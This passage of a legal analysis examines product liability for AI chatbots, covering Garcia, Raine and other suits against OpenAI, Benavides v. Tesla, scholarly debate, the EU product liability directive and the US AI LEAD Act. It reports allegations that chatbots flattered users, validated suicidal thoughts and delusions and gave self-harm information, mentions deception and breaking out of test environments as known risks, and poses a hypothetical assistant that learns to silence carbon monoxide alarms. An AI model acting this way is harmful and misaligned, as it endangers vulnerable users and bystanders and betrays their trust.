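The distinction is awkward for claims about emergent behaviour. People at the company decided to leave out an age check, and the risks of that were easy to foresee. But nobody decided on the particular reply that the model generated, and this falls under ideas and expressions. The ruling is therefore more useful to a claimant who can trace her injury to an ordinary product decision than to one whose only complaint is that the model unexpectedly said something terrible. Ramakrishnan cites *Garcia* as holding that chatbots are products, which is broader than what the judge wrote.

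#### Speech and duty

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment barred the case. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining what made a model's words expressive. She drew on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI system.

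A developer who says that nobody chose or predicted a model's words strengthens its argument that the harm was unforeseeable but weakens its argument that the words were somebody's protected expression.

On negligence, the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty to prevent suicide. The judge accepted that they never had custody or control of him. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" that they can control. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, partly because Google's own staff had warned that people might read too much into text from a chatbot. A general risk of harm to users was enough, so she did not have to show that anyone could have predicted these conversations.

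#### What survived, and the settlement

Garcia's product liability claims survived, including the one for failure to warn. So did her claims for negligence, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, and a negligence claim based on a Florida statute against sexual displays to children online. The judge also allowed her to pursue Google for aiding and abetting, and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, which typically requires offensive physical contact. She added that the claim would have failed even if the conduct had been outrageous enough, because it was aimed at Sewell and his mother was not present.

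In January 2026 the parties and families in several other states settled, on undisclosed terms, so no appeal court would review the judge's refusal to dismiss the case. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in a federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a refusal immediately. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, considers the judge's treatment of the First Amendment "cursory". Other judges may find the order persuasive but don't have to follow it, and Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that an early win of this kind might give claimants false hope.

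### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to Anderson Kill's summary of the case, the parents allege that he turned to ChatGPT in distress, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. Their claims are for both strict product liability and negligence.

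Under the consumer-expectations test, the Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also say that it lacked effective safeguards. A claimant can sometimes point to a more specific design choice. Ramakrishnan, with the Raine complaint in mind, gives the example of a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that tells the model to put great weight on pleasing the user.

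The parents argue that ChatGPT's design and the way OpenAI trained it made such outcomes reasonably foreseeable. An episode from April 2025 gives this argument some general support. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users too much. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed the model to be sycophantic, so this was emergent behaviour in the sense used here, but the company could trace it to training decisions and reverse it.

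Many more lawsuits followed, including *Fox*, *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Lacey*, all filed in California in 2025 and named in the coordination order, San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants in the coordinated cases say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By June 2026 more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). Florida had just filed its own, which also names Sam Altman. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, announced three more in October.

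In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", and a separate lawsuit for his estate alleges that it validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego covers both lawsuits in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams was a bystander who may never have used ChatGPT, so it is hard to say which consumer's expectations should count in her case.

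These are all allegations. A jury might find that ChatGPT produced the responses the families report and still conclude that it did not cause a death.

#### OpenAI's defences

**Misuse.** In its November 2025 answer in *Raine*, OpenAI blamed Adam's improper and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. The company's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbade using the service for self-harm. This defence is weakened by the fact that makers are expected under product law to design for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of service.

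**Causation.** OpenAI also said that Adam had struggled with suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This is probably its best argument in many of these cases, and it may be hard to rebut because nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. But Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the rules on proving causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In failure-to-warn cases, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning.

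A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment, and she has told the federal court that the amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Detailed help with an attack is less sympathetic speech than a conversation with a fictional character.

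In a lawsuit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This raises the familiar dispute about how broadly to describe the harm when deciding whether it was foreseeable. OpenAI could hardly have predicted this gunman's attack, but it was foreseeable that somebody would discuss a planned shooting with ChatGPT.

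Even a successful defence based on the user's own conduct may only reduce the damages, because California courts compare the fault of the claimant and the maker in product cases, as they do in negligence cases.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects what evidence is admissible. California bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence, but the state's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the Raines sued. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, those controls could help show that a safer design was feasible.

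### Rulings on whether software is a product

*Garcia* remains the main ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. No judge in the ChatGPT cases appears to have decided the question by early December 2026. Ramakrishnan and the judge in *Garcia* both rely on earlier rulings about apps and social media, which reached different conclusions.

| Case | Software | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (Florida trial court, 2022) | Ride-hailing app | A product, because the claim concerned the app's design and not the ideas in it |
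| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California trial court, 2023) | Facebook | More like a service, although recommendation algorithms might be different |
| *Social Media Cases* (California trial court, 2023) | Social media platforms | Not products, but the negligence claims could go ahead |
| *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (federal court in California, 2023) | Individual features of social media platforms | Some features are products; the judge considered them one by one |
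| *Ameer v. Lyft* (Missouri appeals court, 2025) | Ride-hailing app | A product |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court in Florida, 2025) | Character.AI | A product so far as the claim concerns the app's design |

The California state rulings are a bad sign for the families suing OpenAI, since most of their cases are in the same court system. In the *Social Media Cases*, the judge thought that product liability was meant for static things, but each user experienced the platforms differently. Users' experiences of a chatbot vary at least as much. Trial judges do not bind one another, so the San Francisco court could still disagree.

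The court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the court found common questions of law and fact, which is a reason to handle lawsuits together before trial. The proceeding's official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", does not mean the court has accepted that ChatGPT is a product. The decision to let the federal lawsuit over the Soelberg killings proceed alongside the state one also leaves that question open.

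Families could win on negligence even if courts reject product liability. In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* stresses that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media.

Some claimants prefer to treat ChatGPT as a service. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois in March 2026 over help ChatGPT gave to someone conducting a lawsuit without a lawyer. Its claims include abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes this as a professional-liability case and notes that the insurer mentions ChatGPT's ability to pass the bar exam. A product claim would have been little use to Nippon Life, which appears to have lost only money. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would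 settle by statute whether AI systems are products or services.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has ruled in a case about a crash involving a partly automated car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly injured.

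Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the car did too little to check whether the driver was paying attention. They also said Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect but let the design and warning claims go to the jury.

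On 1 August 2025 the jury in Miami found for the claimants on both. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and valued the losses at $129 million, of which $59 million was for Benavides's family and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of this was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate anyone, bringing the total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately.

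In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal, which would take the case to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. A jury's verdict sets no precedent, so only an appeal could produce a ruling that other courts in the region must follow.

Autopilot's part in the crash was not very surprising. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The jury could blame Tesla for letting a distracted driver use the software at this junction at all, without deciding whether Tesla could have predicted how the software would behave there. Similarly, Garcia complained about the missing age check. Both claimants focused on a decision with foreseeable risks, about who could use the software or where, rather than on what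 the software would do.

### Sharkey's case for product liability

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks product liability suits AI well, partly because of the doctrine's history. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a carmaker with which he had no contract, because cars exposed people to danger on a new scale. Strict liability followed mid-century, when mass production made it hard for consumers to know how companies made their products. Sharkey sees AI as the next technology in this series.

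Sharkey's second argument is that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep looking for risks after a product is released. Drug companies test their products before the Food and Drug Administration approves them, but some side effects show up only when millions of people take the drug. She expects lawsuits to give AI developers the same incentive, since their models are also used by a far more varied public than any test can represent. She does not think lawsuits are enough in the long run, and would combine them with government review before release.

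Ramakrishnan is less optimistic. A developer that looks for dangers also produces evidence that claimants can use against it, so the threat of liability may discourage testing. Both effects are plausible, and either could be stronger in a particular company.

Sharkey would have courts stop asking whether a product is tangible. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) shows why. Readers of a mushroom encyclopedia became severely ill after relying on it to pick mushrooms, and a federal appeals court rejected their product claim because a book's content is "pure thought and expression". The same court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products. An AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom. It would be odd if product liability for that error depended on whether the system's answer was more like a book or a chart.

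Courts should ask whether the reasons for product liability apply, above all whether the company mass-produces something that could cause widespread harm. ChatGPT qualifies as a product because every user starts with the same underlying system. An AI agent trained further on one law firm's documents to imitate the firm's style looks more like a service. This distinction makes sense for traditional custom software but is less convincing for AI, because the firm's agent would probably run on a mass-market model and could inherit its faults.

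More broadly, Sharkey suggests placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented the harm most easily. This will usually be the developer if the flaw is in the model itself, but it may be the deployer if an age check is missing.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may come to treat AI models as products, but doubts that this would work as well as Sharkey expects. The simplest objection is that product liability requires a commercial sale or distribution. It would therefore not cover a developer that deploys a model internally, lets a thief steal a dangerous model through poor security, or lends an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester can be trusted.

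Product liability is harder to apply when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. If the company does this to help its other business, a court might call the release a commercial distribution. If it has no such motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply. Stretching the rule to cover the second company would have an unwelcome effect. Everyone in the chain of distribution is liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who puts the free model into a free app could be liable as well.

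Ramakrishnan also gives a less dramatic example of internal deployment than the Hugging Face breach. A developer keeps a model to itself but uses it to advertise other products on message boards, where the model encourages a stranger's psychotic delusions about his brother. The stranger then attacks and injures his brother. Because the developer has not distributed the model, the brother has no product claim, although he could still sue for negligence.

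A second objection is that the law of design defects focuses on the finished product, when the failure may lie in how the company tested or supervised it. Suppose software flags suspicious conversations and employees review them. The number of employees the company needs depends on how good the software is. A jury in a negligence case can consider the software and the employees together, but a jury asked about a design defect has to separate them. Asking about "an alternative design" is also confusing if the claimant's complaint is that the company should have run more tests. Because juries usually hear both claims together, the confusion could spread to the negligence claim.

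The third objection is that product liability developed to protect consumers, whose interests can conflict with those of people who never use the product. For example, a developer could train an open model to refuse requests that might help someone start a pandemic, but this would also make the model less useful to legitimate biologists. If the jury asks only what those users expected, it may undervalue the safety of the public. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser in the bomb. They lost their design claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

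### Can courts adapt the doctrine?

One reply to these objections is that courts have changed product liability before and can do so again. This answers some of the objections better than others. Ramakrishnan calls the reply reasonable and is open to it, but doubts that judges or legislatures are very willing to make changes on the scale required.

It is strongest on bystanders. Many states already let them sue, and the order in *Garcia* cites a 1976 decision in which Florida's highest court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, and the jury still held Tesla liable. Courts that use the consumer-expectations test could ask what the public, not just the buyer, may reasonably expect. That would be a fairly modest change, although it might not have helped the claimants in the fertiliser case.

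Sharkey argues that a claimant can use a developer's choices about training data and tests as evidence of a defect. She also points out that a maker's duties continue after the sale. The Third Restatement recognises a duty to warn about serious dangers that the seller later learns of or should learn of. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that other companies supplied. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might similarly have to act when it learns that others are retraining its model to produce child abuse images.

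That is a larger step than it sounds, because *DeVries* was a maritime case and the Court limited the duty to equipment that needed the dangerous part to work. An image generator works without anyone retraining it. A careful developer of a hosted model might also have to watch for misuse and stop it, which is more demanding than a duty to warn. Courts could impose such a duty, but the claim would then look very much like negligence.

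Ramakrishnan would prefer to change negligence law directly, by letting juries infer carelessness from some malfunctions. But the two positions are closer than they seem, because Ramakrishnan could accept strict product liability for a narrow class of alarming behaviour, such as a model actively validating a user's clearly psychotic delusions. Adams's estate says ChatGPT did essentially this to her son.

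Courts seem least likely to adapt product liability law to cover internal deployment. They have already extended "sale" to leases and other commercial arrangements, but in each of these the company supplied a product to someone else. To cover the Hugging Face breach, a court would have to drop the distribution requirement altogether, and it would then be hard to explain why the claim was a product liability claim.

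## Statutes that make AI a product: the EU directive and the US AI LEAD Act

A legislature can settle by statute whether software is a product. The EU has done so in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a product liability directive from 1985 and requires member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal statute with a similar aim, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

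Both texts refer expressly to unexpected behaviour. Neither makes developers pay for all of it, and they draw the line in different places.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), includes software in its definition of a product, whether customers install it, subscribe to it or use it through the cloud. It treats anyone who develops an AI system as a manufacturer. A family suing over a chatbot in the EU could therefore skip most of the argument in *Garcia* about whether a chatbot is a product.

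A developer may still be able to argue that a chatbot's answer is information and therefore not a product. Under recital 13 of the EU directive, neither information nor the content of an e-book is a product. (Recitals precede a directive's articles and help courts interpret them, but are not binding.) The EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea to the old directive in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The claimant would reply that nobody wrote the chatbot's answer and that her complaint is about the software that generated it. Her reply seems stronger because, according to the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution".

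The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who puts a free model into a free app is therefore not liable under it, whereas Ramakrishnan feared that an expanded American rule would make such a hobbyist liable. A company that builds the free model into something it sells is liable for the model's defects. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

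It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a company gives away a model's weights to promote its other business. Recital 14 describes open-source software as software that users can freely use, modify and redistribute. A licence that restricts any of these might take the model outside the exclusion regardless of the company's motives.

### Claimants, losses and defendants

Individuals, but not companies, can claim under the directive, whether or not they bought or used the product. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the product itself and things used only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. If an AI agent deletes a woman's family photographs, for example, she can recover the cost of restoring them, but she may have no loss to claim for if she can restore them from a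 free back-up.

Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. The claim of the stranger who lost $5,000 in the party-supplies fraud would therefore fail under the directive, as it probably would in American negligence law. For losses that are covered, the company cannot limit its liability by contract, and member states cannot cap that liability.

The manufacturer is liable together with the maker of any defective component it built into the product. If an app runs on another company's model and the model is defective, both the app company and the model's developer would normally be liable, and the claimant can recover the whole sum from either. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many leading AI developers are, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor is liable only if no such company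 in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request. A hospital that merely uses an AI system is not among the liable parties, but a company that substantially modifies a system and then supplies it is treated as its manufacturer.

Unlike American product liability, the directive may also cover internal deployment. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. The rules apply once a manufacturer puts the product into service, meaning its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A laboratory in Paris that ran an unreleased model on its own servers might therefore be covered. However, the examples in recital 26 are lifts, machinery and medical devices, and a court might hesitate to add a research model that is still being tested.

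### Defect and proof

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is close to the American consumer-expectations test, but it uses the expectations of the public at large, so it avoids Ramakrishnan's objection that a jury may consider only what the product's users wanted. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe, and developers must allow for foreseeable misuse, including by children. However, the release of a safer model does not by itself prove that the older one was defective.

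Courts must also consider how any ability to learn after sale affects the product. That wording fits an assistant that adapts to its users, but it fits less well when a model's weights never change and a user comes across a dangerous response that was possible from the start. Such a response can still be a defect, but the claimant has to rely on the general test.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would often be hopeless without help for somebody injured by a model that its own makers do not fully understand, so the directive provides two kinds of help. The first is access to evidence. If the claimant can show that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The order can require the defendant to compile new documents from its records and present them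 in a form outsiders can understand. This is a bigger change than it would be in America, because many European countries have nothing like American pre-trial discovery.

The second kind of help consists of presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
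| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The last row is the most useful for AI. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of technical complexity, and it lets a court accept that a claimant faces excessive difficulty without her explaining the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. She still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. That standard helps claimants more in Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced of a fact, than in Ireland, where judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

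### Unexpected behaviour and the development-risk defence

According to recital 32 of the EU directive, a manufacturer who "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" if that behaviour causes harm. But article 11 contains the development-risk defence, which lets the manufacturer escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

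This defence is very useful to a developer facing a claim about behaviour that nobody expected. The recital cannot remove it, because a recital cannot override an article. The recital also explains when a product is defective, while the defence applies only to products that are defective. Together, they mean that unexpected behaviour can make an AI system defective, and that its developer is then liable unless it proves that the defect was undiscoverable.

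The defence is difficult to prove because the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge anywhere, regardless of what the developer knew. If an academic in Seoul has published a paper describing the problem, the defence probably fails.

Under the 1985 directive, the relevant scientific knowledge was what was available when the maker put the product into circulation. The new directive adds the period in which the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. The developer of a cloud-based assistant therefore cannot rely only on what was known at launch if somebody discovered the problem a year later, while the assistant was still running. The article joins the two times with "or", so a defendant might argue that it can choose the more convenient one. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which weakens that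 argument. Control is harder to establish over a model that people have downloaded, because its developer can publish a new version but may be unable to change the copies already in use.

#### What has to be undiscoverable?

The biggest uncertainty is how a court will describe the defect. If everybody knows that models of a certain type sometimes deceive people, but no test can reveal which model will do so or when, it is unclear whether the defect is discoverable.

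Courts disagreed about a similar problem under the old directive. In 1999 a court in Amsterdam accepted the defence for a transfusion of HIV-infected blood, because no available test could have detected the virus in that donation. Two years later, in *A v National Blood Authority*, the English High Court rejected it for blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors already knew that some donated blood carried the infection, and the judge held that the defence does not protect a producer against a known risk merely because nobody can tell which bag is infected. Germany's highest civil court had reasoned similarly in 1995 about an exploding bottle of mineral water.

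Developers will cite the Amsterdam ruling, and claimants the London one. If the English approach prevails, the defence will hardly apply to most of the emergent behaviour that researchers worry about, because they have already described it in print. Deception, sycophancy and breaking out of a test environment would all be known risks. The defence would still be available for a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

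#### The exceptions for updates

Article 11 also provides a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the manufacturer put the product on the market. This defence could have been even broader for a product that learns, but the directive removes it where the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, namely software (including updates), a related digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification.

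These exceptions apply only to the defence that the defect arose later. A developer who cannot use that defence may still rely on the development-risk defence and argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

#### Countries that can drop the defence

According to Recital 59, some member states may think the development-risk defence limits people's protection too much. A member state that already excludes the defence can keep doing so if it notifies the European Commission by the deadline. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines.

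A state can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of product, and the measure must serve the public interest and be proportionate to its aim. The state must justify the measure to the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A government could try to do this for AI systems that act without human approval, for example. If Finland's old exclusion continues, claimants there would not need a separate one for AI.

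### An assistant that learns to silence an alarm

In February 2027 a company launches a home assistant that runs on the company's servers and controls heating, lights and alarms. An update in October lets the assistant learn from which notifications people dismiss. Most carbon monoxide alerts are false and people swipe them away, so by December the assistant has started silencing them in some homes. Nobody at the company intended this or noticed it. One night a boiler in one of those homes leaks carbon monoxide, no alarm sounds, and a lodger who has never used the assistant spends two weeks in hospital.

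The lodger can claim for her injury and lost wages. She should have little trouble showing a defect, since the public can expect a carbon monoxide alarm to sound when there is carbon monoxide. She may also be able to call the failure an obvious malfunction. If injuries of this kind are typical when an alarm fails, the court will presume causation, and the company will have to produce evidence if it argues that she would have slept through the alarm. The boiler maker's share of the blame does not reduce what the company owes her.

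The company then points out that the assistant was harmless in February. This defence fails because the fault came from an update and from software on the company's own servers. The change may also count as a substantial modification, which the directive defines partly as a change that creates a new hazard and that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. If so, the company's failure to foresee the change helps the lodger, because the law treats the modified assistant as a new product and restarts the ten-year limit on claims.

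The company is left with the development-risk defence, and argues that no assistant had ever learned to silence a carbon monoxide alarm. The lodger replies that software trained on people's reactions is known to learn to please them even when that makes them less safe, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. She says the defect was letting the assistant learn about alarms without any fixed limit, which an engineer could have discovered before the update was released. The company's servers had also been recording silenced alerts for weeks.

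She ought to win. The defence would be stronger if the assistant had developed the habit within hours, by a mechanism no researcher had described, but she would still win in a country without the defence.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have been slow to transpose the directive. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption by a member state at the start of 2026. By June, Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania and Croatia were among those that had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Reed Smith's summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive*, described Austria, Bulgaria and Estonia as still preparing legislation and France as consulting. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. At least some of these nine countries will probably miss the deadline.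 Northern Ireland must also meet it, although the United Kingdom has left the EU.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, a claimant there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not be enough to cover AI if the national statute defines a product as a physical object. The claimant may also be able to sue the state for failing to implement the directive.

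The directive is meant to produce the same rules across the EU, and member states may not be stricter or more lenient unless it allows them to. But Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that member states' draft laws differed on the development-risk defence, compensation for non-material harm and disclosure of evidence, and warned that claimants might choose to sue in the most favourable country.

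The old law still applies to products on the market before the deadline. For AI this transition could be short, because a substantial update after the deadline can bring an older system under the new rules.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those against careless deployers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

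The withdrawal mostly affects people whom the product directive does not protect. They include a job applicant whom a hiring system rejects because of her race, a company whose servers an AI agent has damaged, the victim of the party-supplies fraud, and a patient whose hospital used a sound AI system carelessly. They depend on national law or on other EU legislation, such as rules on data protection and discrimination.

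The loss was limited, because the proposal would not have created strict liability. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, and each country would still have decided which losses deserve compensation. The defrauded stranger would have had better prospects in France, which compensates financial loss more readily than Germany does. French law also makes people strictly liable for damage done by things in their keeping, though it is uncertain whether this covers software.

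### The AI LEAD Act

The American bill, S. 2937 (Congressional Record, 2025), would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court on four grounds.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Basis | What must be foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Lack of reasonable care, and normally a reasonable alternative design | Fault | The risk |
| Warnings | Lack of reasonable care in instructions or warnings | Fault | The risk, given the science of the time |
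| Express warranty | The product did not match a specific promise | Strict | Nothing specific |
| Defective condition | The product was unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed | Strict | The use or misuse |

Every ground of liability also requires the developer's failure or the product's defect to be a "proximate cause" of the harm. American courts usually interpret that phrase as excluding unforeseeable kinds of harm.

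The bill's definition of a design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that an emergent behaviour was never part of its design. But the same clause begins by defining design as the product's "intended or known" characteristics, and it is unclear how a behaviour can be both known and unexpected. The claimant must also show that the alternative design would have reduced a *foreseeable* risk, so the developer could still argue that the risk was unforeseeable. In Europe the burden would instead fall on the developer, who would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

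Two provisions make this easier for her. She does not need to show an alternative design if the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". And a court may infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and nothing else fully explains this one. The second provision would help a claimant who can show that an AI agent went badly wrong but not why.

The bill's strict ground makes a developer liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it took "all possible care". The wording is close to that of the Second Restatement, under which claimants challenged product designs. The bill does not define an unreasonably dangerous condition, so courts would have to decide whether the strict ground covers designs or only manufacturing defects. If it covers designs, few claimants would try to prove carelessness. If it covers only manufacturing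 defects, it would do little for claimants harmed by emergent behaviour, which is rarely a fault in a single copy.

The bill does address one of Ramakrishnan's criticisms of product liability, that juries look only at the finished product. It defines design to include selecting training data and training, testing and auditing the system. A claimant could therefore argue that the developer ran too few tests without having to present this as a flaw in the software.

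The AI LEAD Act is less well suited to AI that changes. Both the design test and the strict ground apply to the product as it was when sold or distributed. In the home assistant example, the lodger would have to argue that the October update was a new distribution, or that the assistant's ability to learn the habit was already a defect when the company supplied it. The EU directive expressly addresses this problem.

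#### Losses, and who may sue

The American bill covers many more kinds of loss than the European directive. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, emotional distress and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". Under the bill, the stranger in the party case could claim her $5,000 if she proved one of the four grounds.

The AI LEAD Act is unclear about whether a company could sue. The bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes corporations. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general, which leaves out companies such as Hugging Face. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but a defendant would rely on it to argue that companies cannot sue.

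The definition of a developer includes someone who builds an AI system for their own use. But the design test and the strict liability ground still require a sale or distribution, so probably neither covers internal deployment.

#### Deployers and waivers

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it in a way that causes the harm. Using the system as its developer intended does not count as substantial modification or misuse. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then try to recover the money from the developer. Otherwise, a deployer that has not modified or misused the system in these ways can ask to be dismissed from the case once the developer is a party.

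This protects a small business that bought a chatbot in good faith, but also a deployer that was merely careless, for example by ignoring weeks of complaints. A claimant could still sue under state law, because the bill overrides it only where the two conflict and allows states to give people stronger protection.

Under the AI LEAD Act, developers and deployers could not use their terms and conditions to waive a person's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit their own liability. This would probably stop them from forcing claimants into private arbitration. The EU directive forbids limits on liability but has no rule on the choice of forum.

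### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The most common complaint about laws like these is that they slow innovation. Durbin and Hawley answer in their bill's findings that unpredictable liability hurts companies as well as the public, and that a federal framework would give developers the certainty to continue innovating. Their argument would be more persuasive if the bill made clear whether developers would be strictly liable for a bad design.

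The bill also would not give companies a single national rule, because stronger state laws would remain in force. A developer could comply with the federal standard and still be held liable under a state's. The sponsors evidently chose a minimum standard over uniformity, which helps claimants but makes the promised predictability harder to achieve.

Another objection is based on the First Amendment, which OpenAI and Character Technologies have both invoked. The bill's findings address this by stating that it sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech", but the courts would decide whether that is true. If a court held that a model's answers were protected expression, the finding would not prevent a claim based on them from failing.

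The AI LEAD Act also defines AI very broadly, as any software that uses computational methods, "whether dynamic or static", to make or support predictions, recommendations or decisions. An ordinary satnav or loan calculator would qualify, although neither behaves in ways that surprise its maker. The EU directive avoids having to define AI by covering all software.

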